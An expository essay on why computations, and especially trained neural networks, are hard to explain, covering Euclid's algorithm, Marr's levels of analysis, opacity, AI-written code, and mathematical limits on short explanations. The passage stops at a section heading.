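# Why Computation Is Hard to Explain, and Whether Natural Language Can Explain It

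## What it means to explain a computation

Explaining a computation means giving a person a correct account of what a program or machine does with its inputs, how it gets from inputs to outputs, or why it produced a particular output. Programmers have needed such accounts for as long as there have been programs, and philosophers of science, cognitive scientists and, more recently, courts have argued over what makes one good. Computations are unusually easy to observe, since a computer can record every step it takes, but people who have the whole record often still cannot say what the steps achieve. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, make this problem worse because no person wrote the rules they follow.

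### One computation in four versions

Euclid's algorithm is small enough to show in full. It finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both exactly. Given 1071 and 462, it divides the larger by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and goes on dividing until nothing remains:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last nonzero remainder. These three lines are a *trace*, a complete record of the steps a computation took on one input. A reader can use it to repeat the run and check the arithmetic.

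As code, with "a mod b" standing for the remainder when b divides a, the same procedure looks like this:

```
function gcd(a, b)
    while b ≠ 0
        remainder := a mod b
        a := b
        b := remainder
    return a
```

The code covers every pair of positive whole numbers. A reader can run it on another pair and change it if something goes wrong. But neither the trace nor the code contains the sentence most people would want first: *the program returns the largest number that divides both inputs exactly.* Someone who knows that sentence can predict that 30 and 42 will give 6 without ever having seen the code.

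None of this yet shows why 21 is right. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 147, which is what remains after subtracting 462 twice from 1071. Conversely, any number that divides both 462 and 147 also divides 1071. So (1071, 462) has the same common divisors as (462, 147), and the same holds at each later step, down to (21, 0), whose greatest common divisor is 21. The remainders shrink every time and cannot fall below zero, so the process has to stop. Euclid's own proof, which Clark University's *Proposition 2* reproduces with a commentary, shows that the final number divides both of the originals and that any greater common divisor would have to divide a number smaller than itself. The commentary adds that Euclid assumed without proof that the subtraction comes to an end, and that a modern treatment needs an explicit axiom there.

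The versions are useful for different things, as a small bug shows. Suppose a programmer types "while b > 1" instead of "while b ≠ 0". On 1071 and 462, the faulty program produces the same trace and answer as the correct one, so nobody could find the bug by studying that trace. On 7 and 3, it stops too soon and returns 3. A reader with only the code could not tell that this is a mistake, since 3 is exactly what that code computes. The reader needs the English sentence to see that 3 is wrong, because it does not divide 7, and needs the code to fix the bug.

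In everyday speech, "explain" can mean several things at once, so it helps to distinguish four terms. A *description* is an account of what a system is or what it did; the code and the trace are both descriptions. A *prediction* is a claim about what the system will output on an untried input. An *explanation* answers a why-question, such as why the answer was 21 and not 7. A *justification* is a reason to believe that the answer is correct.

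Someone can predict an output without being able to explain it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on explaining neural networks by their internal mechanisms, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare a bare prediction to an oracle's prophecy, which a listener may trust because of the oracle's track record but not for any reason that comes from the subject matter. An explanation also need not justify the output. "The loop stopped early because the programmer wrote > 1" fully explains why the faulty program returned 3, but gives nobody a reason to believe that 3 is correct. For the correct program, unlike most computations, the explanation and the justification are nearly the same, because the fact that each step preserves the common divisors both accounts for the output and proves it right.

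### Marr's levels

The Euclid example also mixes questions about the task, the method and the machine. The usual way to sort them comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) argued that the nervous system needs to be understood at four nearly independent levels. Marr (1982) reduced these to three and applied them to any machine that processes information.

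Marr illustrates his three levels with a supermarket cash register. The top level, the *computational*, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, so one can prove that addition is the right operation. The next level, *representation and algorithm*, covers how the machine writes numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them, such as adding decimal digits from the right with a carry. The bottom level, *implementation*, is the physical form. A child using a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register built from transistors.

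In Euclid's example, the top level is the GCD and the purpose of finding it, such as reducing the fraction 462/1071 to 22/51. The middle level is the procedure, and several would work. One can take remainders, as above, or split both numbers into primes (1071 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11) and multiply the primes they share. The English sentence about the largest common divisor is true of both procedures, so a reader cannot tell from it which one is running. The bottom level is the paper or silicon used to carry out the procedure.

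Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so he argued that a correct explanation must be at the same level as what it explains. If the program returns 3 for 7 and 3, we shouldn't look for the explanation in the chip's voltages, even though a full account of them would include everything that happened. Marr also pointed out that a representation makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see. Powers of 10 are easier to spot than powers of 2 in decimal notation, and the reverse is true in binary. The choice of representation matters for a neural network that learned to compute GCDs.

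### Programs that nobody wrote

A *neural network* is a program that consists mostly of numbers. Its basic unit, the node, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs the result. A weight determines how strongly one node's output counts at the next. Nodes are arranged in *layers*, and information passes through them from input to output. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer while it processes an input. Activations change with every input, even after training has ended and the weights are fixed.

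Software sets the weights automatically, through training. It compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. A *language model* is a network trained in this way on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly making a prediction and adding it to the text.

As a result, engineers who have a network's weights can trace it perfectly, logging every activation and rerunning any input with the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist being able to see and move each atom at will, and they find it strange that understanding does not follow. They say this is because no human drew a blueprint. The person who wrote Euclid's loop had a reason for each line, and we could ask what it was. People define a trained network's task and choose its architecture,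 examples and measure of error, but the training procedure sets the individual weights. In Marr's terms, engineers know the implementation completely but have to discover the algorithm.

People who know what task a network was trained on may still not know what the finished network computes. Charton (2023) showed this in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, using the problem that Euclid's algorithm solves. Charton trained small transformers, the type of network that also underlies most language models, on random pairs of numbers up to a million, written out digit by digit. The pair 1071 and 462 becomes nine symbols: a plus sign, four digits, a plus sign and three digits. At each layer, a network of the standard size in these experiments holds 512 numbers per symbol, or about 4,600 for this pair.

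The network, when trained on decimal digits, gave the right answer for 84.7% of random pairs. But when the true GCD was 21, it answered 1 in every test case, so we should expect it to get Euclid's pair wrong. Charton found that three rules account for practically all of its outputs, including the errors. The network gives the same answer to all pairs with the same GCD. It is correct only when that GCD is a product of a number from {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and a number from {1, 5, 25}. Otherwise, it returns the largest such product that divides the true GCD, which is 1 when the GCD is 21.

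This is hard to see from the overall score because small GCDs are so common. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, and the network gets those right, but it correctly predicts only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. Someone who read only the training code would say that the network computes greatest common divisors, and would be wrong about most of those 100 values.

The pattern follows from the notation, as Marr's remark would suggest. The last digits of a decimal number show whether 2 or 5 divides it, but not whether 3 or 7 does. When Charton wrote the numbers in base 2, the network correctly identified only GCDs that were powers of 2. In base 420, which has many small prime factors, accuracy rose to 96.8%. Charton interprets this as the networks learning to use the final digits. His explanation predicts the outputs very well, but the evidence that it describes the mechanism is less direct,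 because he inferred it from the networks' answers to chosen inputs without examining their internals. The rules also partly broke down when he trained networks on examples with all GCDs equally common. The explanation is further limited to small networks that did only this task.

Several groups analyzed the insides of neural networks trained on modular addition and reached different conclusions about how they work. In modular addition, numbers wrap round after a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to comparisons that failed to separate levels of abstraction. The circuits differ from network to network, but the paper finds one common solution when it describes them more abstractly. It uses Marr's scheme only in hindsight, to make sense of the disagreement.

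Language models are much harder to explain. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying them as cognitive scientists study the human mind, with established techniques at each of Marr's levels. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods give partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities people value in these models.

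### Testing an explanation by intervention

Someone who has both the trace and the code can still be wrong about why a program did what it did. The standard way to test an explanation is an *intervention*, which means changing an internal state and observing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

After its first step, Euclid's program holds 462 and 147. If the explanation above is right, the answer now depends only on the common divisors of these two numbers. We can test this by pausing the program there and changing 147. If we replace it with 148, the program should return 2, the GCD of 462 and 148. If we replace it with 609, which is 147 plus 462, the program should still return 21, because adding a multiple of one number to the other doesn't change their common divisors. Both predictions hold. The second is perhaps the stronger test, since someone without the explanation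 would have little reason to expect such a large change to leave the answer the same.

For a neural network, the same test means changing an activation in the middle of a run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can do this at any point and to any precision, which few natural sciences allow. But the test's usefulness depends on how specific the explanation is, since no intervention can refute an explanation too vague to rule out any outcome.

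### Explained to whom

Philosophers disagree about whether a list of weights is already an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that it is, using the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. The network's classification can be deduced from all its weights, its architecture, the input values and the rule that it picks the most probable class, and one classical theory of explanation requires just such a deduction. On their view, the deduction is an explanation however long and complex it is, even if people can't understand it. They use *interpretation* to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

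In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) say that something explains an aspect of a system to a group only if working through it makes a representative member of that group understand that aspect. In their example, a car's navigation system leads the driver off the motorway and straight back on because of a radio message about an accident. The message log explains the detour to an engineer, but most drivers wouldn't understand the log and would need only a symbol on the map. The definition requires people to understand, not just feel that they do, and whether a convincing account is also true is a separate question.

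Much of this dispute is about the word "explain", since both sides agree that a person can have all of a network's weights and understand nothing. But if reciting the weights counts as explaining, anyone with access to a network can already explain everything it does, and the complaint that people can't explain such systems is false by definition. The audience-relative sense doesn't rule out that complaint. In that sense, the *explanation gap* is the difference between what a computational system does and what people can correctly explain about it.

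Under European law, an explanation of an automated decision about an individual must suit its audience. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand and use to challenge the decision, and that merely handing over an algorithm would not provide one. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* cites paragraph 59 of the judgment, where the court also treats a detailed step-by-step description, or trace, as insufficient.

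Does growing complexity create an explanation gap that widens as systems grow? And can natural language, such as ordinary English or German, close it? The answers may depend on who is asking. An engineer who has to repair a system needs an account precise enough to show which part to change. An auditor needs one that outsiders can check. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had given to each of the customer's details, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after, so that she could verify the result. A competent auditor could learn a good deal from that file, but the customer might still not know why she had been refused a telephone.

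## The argument that growing complexity outruns explanation

The claim that the explanation gap must widen rests on three premises:

1. Computational systems can keep growing without anyone understanding them, because they work whether or not anyone does.
2. People's capacity to follow a system does not grow along with it.
3. An adequate explanation of a system has to grow with the system.

If all three hold, an adequate explanation eventually becomes more than people can follow, and from then on the gap widens as systems grow.

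Premise 3 is the contested one, and Euclid's algorithm suggests why. Running it on a pair of 1,000-digit numbers usually produces a far longer trace than running it on 1071 and 462, but the sentence "the program returns the largest number that divides both inputs exactly" describes both runs.

Much also depends on how fast an explanation has to grow as the network does. Engineers measure a network's size by its *parameters*, the numbers set by training, nearly all of which are weights. If an explanation had to grow in proportion to the parameters, a network a million times larger would need an explanation a million times longer. If it grew only with the number of zeros in the parameter count, going from a million parameters to a trillion would double its length. Either way, the explanation would eventually become too long for a reader of fixed capacity, but with the slower growth this might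 not happen at any size people will ever build.

### Systems that work without anyone understanding them

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) gives the reason for premise 1 in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He argues that computational systems can be arbitrarily complex because they can function without any human understanding them. Their owners can judge performance by monitoring inputs and outputs. Adding a component often makes a system more efficient or helps it comply with some rule, so components accumulate.

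Language models show how far complexity can grow. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), the company's largest model at the time had 675 billion parameters. Its successor has 1.05 trillion, 56% more, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Reading all of the successor's parameters at one per second, without a break, would take a person about 33,000 years.

That figure probably overstates how complicated the model is. Mistral Large 4 is a *mixture of experts*, a network divided into many parts, only some of which run on any given piece of text. About 52 billion parameters are active at a time, and the same reader would need about 1,650 years to read those. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could perform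 as well if trained alone. But even if most of the parameters are dispensable, the company could add 375 billion of them without anyone having to know what each one does.

AI-written code now raises the same issue for ordinary software. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. One engineer oversaw up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at a time, and they finished the port in 11 days. The change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line a second without stopping would take slightly longer than the port took.

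Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old, but he relied mainly on a test suite with more than a million checks and on separate copies of Claude told to find faults in each change. He reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it) and says his team has fixed them all. He works for Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral source. But Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the port is running on millions of devices.

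One closely watched port may be a special case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in) per engineer. By April 2026 the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it attributed about 90% of them to AI. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each had doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

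The software did not get visibly worse, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones, a common sign of trouble, fell slightly. This fits premise 1 well, but He and colleagues warn that such measures are coarse and miss incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They also chose an unusually favorable site, a company that put no limit on its developers' AI use. A low number of reversals is evidence that the code works, but not that anyone at the company could explain it.

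### How much people can follow

Data from the same company gives some support to premise 2, that human capacity stays the same. As the review load doubled, the median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This doesn't measure capacity, because a reviewer may have read a change carefully and had nothing to say.

Nobody can inspect everything that goes into a neural network either. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled pictures, is one of the most widely used datasets in machine learning. Sarkar calculates that fifty people would need nearly 300 eight-hour days to check its labels at 30 seconds per image. Racist and misogynist labels stayed in it for years before anyone looked for them, and in that time thousands of researchers built models with them.

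But people work in groups and use machines, so premise 2 may be false if "people" includes people with computers. Philosophers disagreed about this in the case of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof used a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, recounts that Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could not survey such a proof because nobody could check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration with the help of a computer.

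If Teller is right, a programmer with an AI reviewer can follow more code than a programmer alone. But the programmer then needs a reason to trust the AI's report other than having read the code. An unaided person's memory does not grow as the technology improves.

### Kinds of opacity and their remedies

The argument is about systems that people cannot follow, which can happen in several ways. The usual starting point is a definition from the philosophy of science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Euclid's algorithm is opaque to a pupil who hasn't studied it, but not essentially opaque, because the pupil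 can learn it. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they carry out so many computations so fast that no person or group could reproduce or understand them in practice.

Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that people recognized natural, psychological and social processes as opaque in this sense long before AI. For example, we can track what goes into many brain processes and what comes out, but not what happens in between.

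The gap between complexity and explanation can widen only if opacity comes in degrees. San Pedro defends that view in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, and Beisbart likewise defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Neither definition separates the reasons someone might not know. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three: secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning works at a useful scale and how people reason. The distinction matters in practice because the best way to make a system transparent depends on what makes it opaque, as *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) argues.

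COMPAS, a program that informs pretrial detention decisions in the United States, is an example of secrecy. Lazar notes that it is a company's intellectual property and that the company does not reveal how it works. The remedy is disclosure, to the defendant or at least to an independent auditor, because even expertise in statistics does not help a defendant if the program's workings stay secret.

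Bun's code is public, but someone who has never programmed can't read it. One of its functions decides what happens when two things in a file have the same name. A programmer could explain in a minute the main rule, which is that under certain conditions a name defined in the file takes precedence over one imported from another file. The reader lacks programming skill, so a translation into everyday terms or a programming course would solve the problem.

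Mistral publishes the weights of Mistral Large 4, but even experts can't say what most of them are for. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies networks that process images, prefers to call them "glass boxes" rather than "black boxes". The remedies for this lack of understanding are to research what the weights mean or to use a simpler model instead.

The argument about growth concerns this mismatch rather than secrecy or a reader's lack of training, since a ten-line program can be as secret as a large one and as baffling to a non-programmer. A law that only forced companies to publish their models' weights would end the secrecy but leave the mismatch unchanged.

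### Whether an explanation has to grow

Sarkar defends something close to premise 3. He says that an explanation of a model's prediction translates from the language of computation into the language of practice, and also compresses. Anything short of a complete list of the parameters and activations loses information. But experiments have found that too much information overwhelms people and undermines the explanation, which limits how much an explanation can contain. On this version of the argument, explanations stay about the same length as models grow, so they leave out more and become less faithful to what the model did.

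The obvious objection is that an explanation can safely leave out details that have no bearing on the question. A liter of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, more than 20 billion times as many as Mistral Large 4 has parameters. Yet the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the air's pressure p, volume V, amount n and temperature T in one line, using a constant R. If we heat a sealed, rigid bottle of air from 300 to 330 kelvin (27 to 57 °C), the law correctly predicts that the pressure will rise by 10%, and the same short calculation works for a bottle a thousand times larger.

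In this case the complete record would be less useful than the short law. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would only produce a huge amount of tape, and we could not recognize turbulence or temperature in it unless we already had those concepts.

Sarkar makes a similar point himself. The standard equations for fluid flow leave out the fact that fluids consist of particles, and he says individual parameters may likewise be the wrong level of abstraction for explaining a network. I don't think this fits well with his claim about compression.

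An explanation of a larger model has to leave out more detail, but if a suitable level of abstraction exists, it leaves out no more of what the reader wanted to know.

Beisbart raises a related dilemma for Humphreys. If we divide a climate simulation into a few large steps, such as the state of the model at each date, those steps are relevant, but a scientist can know their outcomes. If we divide it into single additions, there are too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Neither division gives us a process with relevant steps that people can't know.

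One reply, which Beisbart takes from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, is to ask whether the computation was carried out correctly. Any of the additions could contain an error, so they all matter for that purpose, and nobody can check them all by hand. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for some purposes than for others. As the computation grows, verifying a result step by step takes more work, but finding out why sea levels rise in the simulation may not.

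### Abstractions that programmers design

The gas law works because the molecules behave alike and their differences average out. Differences in a program don't average out in this way. Changing "b ≠ 0" to "b > 1" was enough to break Euclid's algorithm for 7 and 3. Large programs can still be described briefly because programmers divide them into *modules*. Each module has an *interface*, a fixed set of requests that it accepts and the results that it must return.

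An operating system has millions of lines of code, but a program that saves a photograph only has to give it a file name and the data. The same request works for a hard disk, a memory stick or a server in another country. The photo program's developer can explain what happens ("the system stores the picture under this name") without reading any of the code that does it. If engineers add support for a hundred new kinds of disk, the system grows but that explanation stays the same.

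Sumner had Claude port Bun from Zig to Rust file by file and keep its architecture, so that his team could go on maintaining it. He says that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code. The port is good evidence that software can work without anyone having read all of it, but poor evidence that complexity is outrunning explanation, because the million new lines kept a structure that people had designed and already knew.

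Designed abstractions sometimes fail. Programmers use a line called an *assertion* to check that something is true, and they usually think of it as doing nothing else. One assertion in Bun also added a file to a list that the program needed for updating web pages during development. In Zig, that line ran in every version of the program. The almost identical line in Rust is left out of the version that users receive, along with everything inside it, so the file was never added to the list and page updates broke in some projects. The developers' own test version still worked. To understand the fault, an engineer had to look beyond the usual description of assertions to the rules of each language. But those rules are written down, so once someone had checked them, the cause and the fix were clear.

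### What changes when a system is trained

Lazar distinguishes complex systems from inscrutable ones. A product like ChatGPT is complex because it has many layers, including the training data, several rounds of training, content filters and the software around the model. People assembled those layers and can at least say what each is for. The model inside is inscrutable because it relates an enormous number of variables to one another, often in ways that jump or change direction where we expect a smooth trend. A credit model might raise an applicant's score as income increases, then lower it, then raise it again.

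Ordinary training doesn't require a group of nodes to do only one job, or to communicate with the rest of the network through a fixed interface. A short, accurate account of the trained network may still exist, but researchers who find one have to show that it holds, because no programmer designed the network to fit it.

Short explanations of trained networks sometimes succeed. Charton's three rules predicted practically all the answers of a network that held thousands of numbers per layer. So premise 3 is false if it means that every trained network needs an explanation about as long as its list of parameters. This does not show that large language models have equally short explanations, because Charton's network did only one thing.

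Developers build larger language models so that they will do more, whereas a larger bottle of gas does nothing new. Lazar lists translation, chess, some mathematics and the use of other software among the abilities that models have gained from training only to predict missing or upcoming text. Researchers did not know why these abilities arose and could not predict which would come next. A complete account of such a model has to cover every ability that doesn't follow from the others.

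This suggests a more defensible version of premise 3, in which the explanation grows with the number of independent regularities in a system's behavior, not with its parameter count. The gap could then widen even if each ability had a short explanation, because there would be more explanations to learn. It could also stay the same or shrink if a few mechanisms served many abilities. Mathematics sets some limits on how short a description can be, but researchers would have to study a particular language model to find out how many independent regularities it has.

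### Whether explanation has to win the race

Sarkar concludes that explanation may never keep up with growing complexity, and that this is less of a problem than it seems. Useful models usually come before explanations of them, and some are useful even when they are wrong. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the movements of the planets with an Earth-centered theory. Explanations also take labor and computing power, and most uses of technology are mundane. He cites interviews and diary studies in which people who used media recommendations and search suggestions rarely wanted an explanation.

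He also observes that people explain themselves to each other without knowing anything about their neurons. In one of his examples, a mother wants to know what could justify her son eating some of his brother's dessert, and the boy says that his brother stole a sausage from him first. The length of his answer depends on her question, not on the size of his brain. This is another objection to premise 3, at least for explanations of single decisions, although a short answer that satisfies the listener may still be untrue.

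The point about usefulness is that even if the gap widens, this won't matter much in most cases. That depends on being able to tell the low-stakes uses from the rest. But Sarkar himself expects larger models to be more general, so the same model may end up suggesting films and assessing patients.

Lazar would not accept usefulness as a substitute for explanation where governments or companies use these systems to govern people, for instance by deciding who receives a visa or which posts a platform removes. He argues that even if they used that power for good ends, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that it is legitimate, which requires that the powerful be able to explain their decisions. A few accurate pages on how the decisions are made might meet this standard, but a printout of a trillion parameters would not.

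## What mathematics says about short explanations

Whether a few pages can accurately explain a given system is partly a mathematical question. Several theorems limit what anyone can find out about a program, how short a description of it can be, and how easily that description can be found. These theorems are relevant to premise 3, that an explanation has to grow with the system, but each rules out less than it first appears to.

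### No general procedure for what programs do

The best-known limit is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers what a program does, such as returning the greatest common divisor of two inputs, rather than how its code is written, such as whether it contains a while loop.

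The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. Suppose we had a detector that recognized every program that computes GCDs. To find out whether some program P stops on some input, we could write a new program that runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then applies Euclid's algorithm to its own two input numbers. The new program computes GCDs if P stops, but never reaches Euclid's algorithm if P runs forever. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property of what a program computes.

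Even a short program can be hard to explain. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who could prove whether this program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Rice's theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that explanation gets harder as systems grow.

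Particular programs can still be analyzed. A short proof shows that Euclid's algorithm returns the GCD, and testing the version with "b > 1" on 7 and 3 shows that it does not. Programmers can also write in restricted languages that exclude certain errors, attach a proof to their code, or use a checker that never misses a certain kind of error but sometimes raises a false alarm.

The theorem does not apply to many neural networks. A network with fixed weights, a fixed number of layers and a limit on the size of its input always finishes, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, we can answer any question about its outputs by trying every input. That takes 1,048,576 runs for a network with 20 yes/no inputs, but a network with 300 has more input combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so trying them all would take too much work.

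### Most functions have no short description

A counting argument is more directly about length. Suppose a system answers yes or no based on 20 yes/no facts, as a simple credit check might. Its behavior is a table with one answer for each of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of facts. Each answer can be yes or no, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, or *functions*.

The number of short explanations is limited. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so a text of 1,000 words takes 17,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^17,001 texts of up to 1,000 words, including nonsense. Each text can describe at most one function exactly, so fewer than one function in 2^1,031,575 has an exact description that short. Written as a decimal, that fraction begins with about 310,000 zeros.

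A better language would not shorten the description of a typical function, since it would only change which texts describe which functions. Describing a typical function of 20 inputs takes about as many bits as its table has entries, or roughly 62,000 words. With 40 inputs, it takes more than 60 billion words. The same limit applies to any method that passes information through a short text, including natural language autoencoders, which turn a network's activations into text and back.

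Mathematicians measure the length of a function's shortest description by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. Switching to another programming language changes this number by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can calculate it for every function, so people often know only an upper limit. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) builds a theory of explanation on this measure, defining an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the original model.

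For most functions, no short text can be even roughly right. If we fill in the table by tossing a coin for each entry, any text written beforehand will match about half of the entries. Rao calculates that its chance of matching at least three quarters of them is at most e^(−N/8), where N is the number of entries. For 20 inputs, this chance is so small that multiplying it by the number of short texts still gives a negligible probability.

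The proof of this result only works for explanations up to about 18% of the full table's length, not almost the full length, as Rao states. For a function with 20 inputs, 18% of the table is still about 11,000 words. The same calculation shows that, for nearly every such function, even the most accurate text of up to 1,000 words is right on fewer than 58% of the input combinations, little better than guessing.

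### Why learned functions are different

The counting argument is about functions picked at random, but the data used to train networks has structure. In a credit dataset, for example, people who missed payments last year are more likely to miss them this year.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, makes a similar reply to other researchers' claimed proof that no practical amount of computation could achieve human-like intelligence by learning from data. Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how inputs and outputs are distributed in the data. Any repaired proof would also have to deal with a system's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to learn some functions rather than others. The objection also applies to explanation, because what holds for nearly all functions may fail for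 the few that training produces.

We can also show directly that a trained network's function is far from typical. In principle, a short program could reproduce one of Charton's GCD networks exactly by generating the same random training pairs, starting from the same random weights and repeating the training. A table of the network's answers for all pairs of numbers up to a million, by contrast, would have a trillion entries.

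Charton's three rules are also a short description of the network, and unlike the training program, they are an explanation a person can use. Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the minimal cognitive resources a person needs to understand a function. This seems reasonable as a lower bound for predicting every output, but the real effort could be far greater.

Rao does take the structure of data into account. If a function's output changes only gradually with its inputs, we can approximate it by dividing the input space into small boxes and giving one value for each box. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which for a table of data is the number of columns. Real data usually fills only a small part of that space, so only the boxes in that part matter. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 dimensions lies close to a surface with only 10, so the exponent falls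 from 1,000 to 10.

This is an enormous reduction, but dividing each of the 10 dimensions into ten parts still gives 10 billion boxes. These numbers are upper limits, because one value per box is always enough and a much shorter description may exist. For example, "The output is the average of all the inputs" is one line for any number of dimensions.

### Trading length for error

Rao's *complexity gap theorem* applies to every function. If an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the explanation's output must differ from the model's on at least one input. An explanation that matched the model on every input would compute the same function, so the model's complexity could not exceed the explanation's by more than that constant.

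A short description that is wrong for at least one input may still be right for nearly all of them. Suppose a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs returns yes when more than half of the inputs are yes, except for 1,000 arbitrary combinations, where it returns the opposite. The ten-word description "yes if more than half of the inputs are yes" is wrong for only those 1,000 combinations out of 1,048,576, or about 0.1%. Correcting it by listing the exceptions at 20 bits each would take up to 20,000 bits, or nearly 1,200 words. A code that ignores the order of the list needs only about 11,500 bits, but that is still hundreds of words, and for most choices of exceptions we couldn't do much better.

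The ten words should be enough for someone who wants to know roughly how the system works. But the 0.1% is a share of possible combinations, not of actual cases, so the sentence could be wrong much more often if many real applicants have one of the exceptional combinations. Rare exceptions also matter when a single mistake can do serious harm, as in a system that sets drug doses, or when somebody is looking for them, as a fraudster would. They also matter to the people they affect. If the system refuses an applicant with 15 favorable facts out of 20, the majority rule doesn't explain why.

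Rao defines two measures of error that separate these situations. *Expected error* is the average error over the inputs the system is likely to receive, and *worst-case error* is the largest error on any input. If all combinations are equally likely, the majority rule has a small expected error, but its worst-case error is as large as possible because it sometimes returns yes when the function returns no.

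Rao concludes from the gap theorem that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Regulators would have to choose between limiting how complex a deployed model may be, accepting some error and setting standards for it, and giving up on explanations that people can understand. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, may conflict with the demand for accuracy.

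The trilemma relies on worst-case error, so a single wrong input counts against an explanation. Rao argues that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity between model and explanation grows, but the bound in the proof doesn't depend on the size of that gap. The trilemma therefore doesn't rule out a short explanation that is right about a very complex model 99.9% of the time. A regulator could reasonably accept such an explanation if someone had checked which cases it gets wrong.

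Explanations of single decisions can avoid much of the problem. A *local* explanation only has to match the model on inputs close to the one in question, so for the same worst-case error it never has to be longer than an explanation of the whole model. For example, another applicant has 15 favorable facts and is accepted. Including her own, 211 combinations differ from hers in at most two facts. If the 1,000 exceptions are scattered at random, there is about an 82% chance that none of them is among these 211, in which case the majority rule is correct for all 211.

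### Processes without shortcuts

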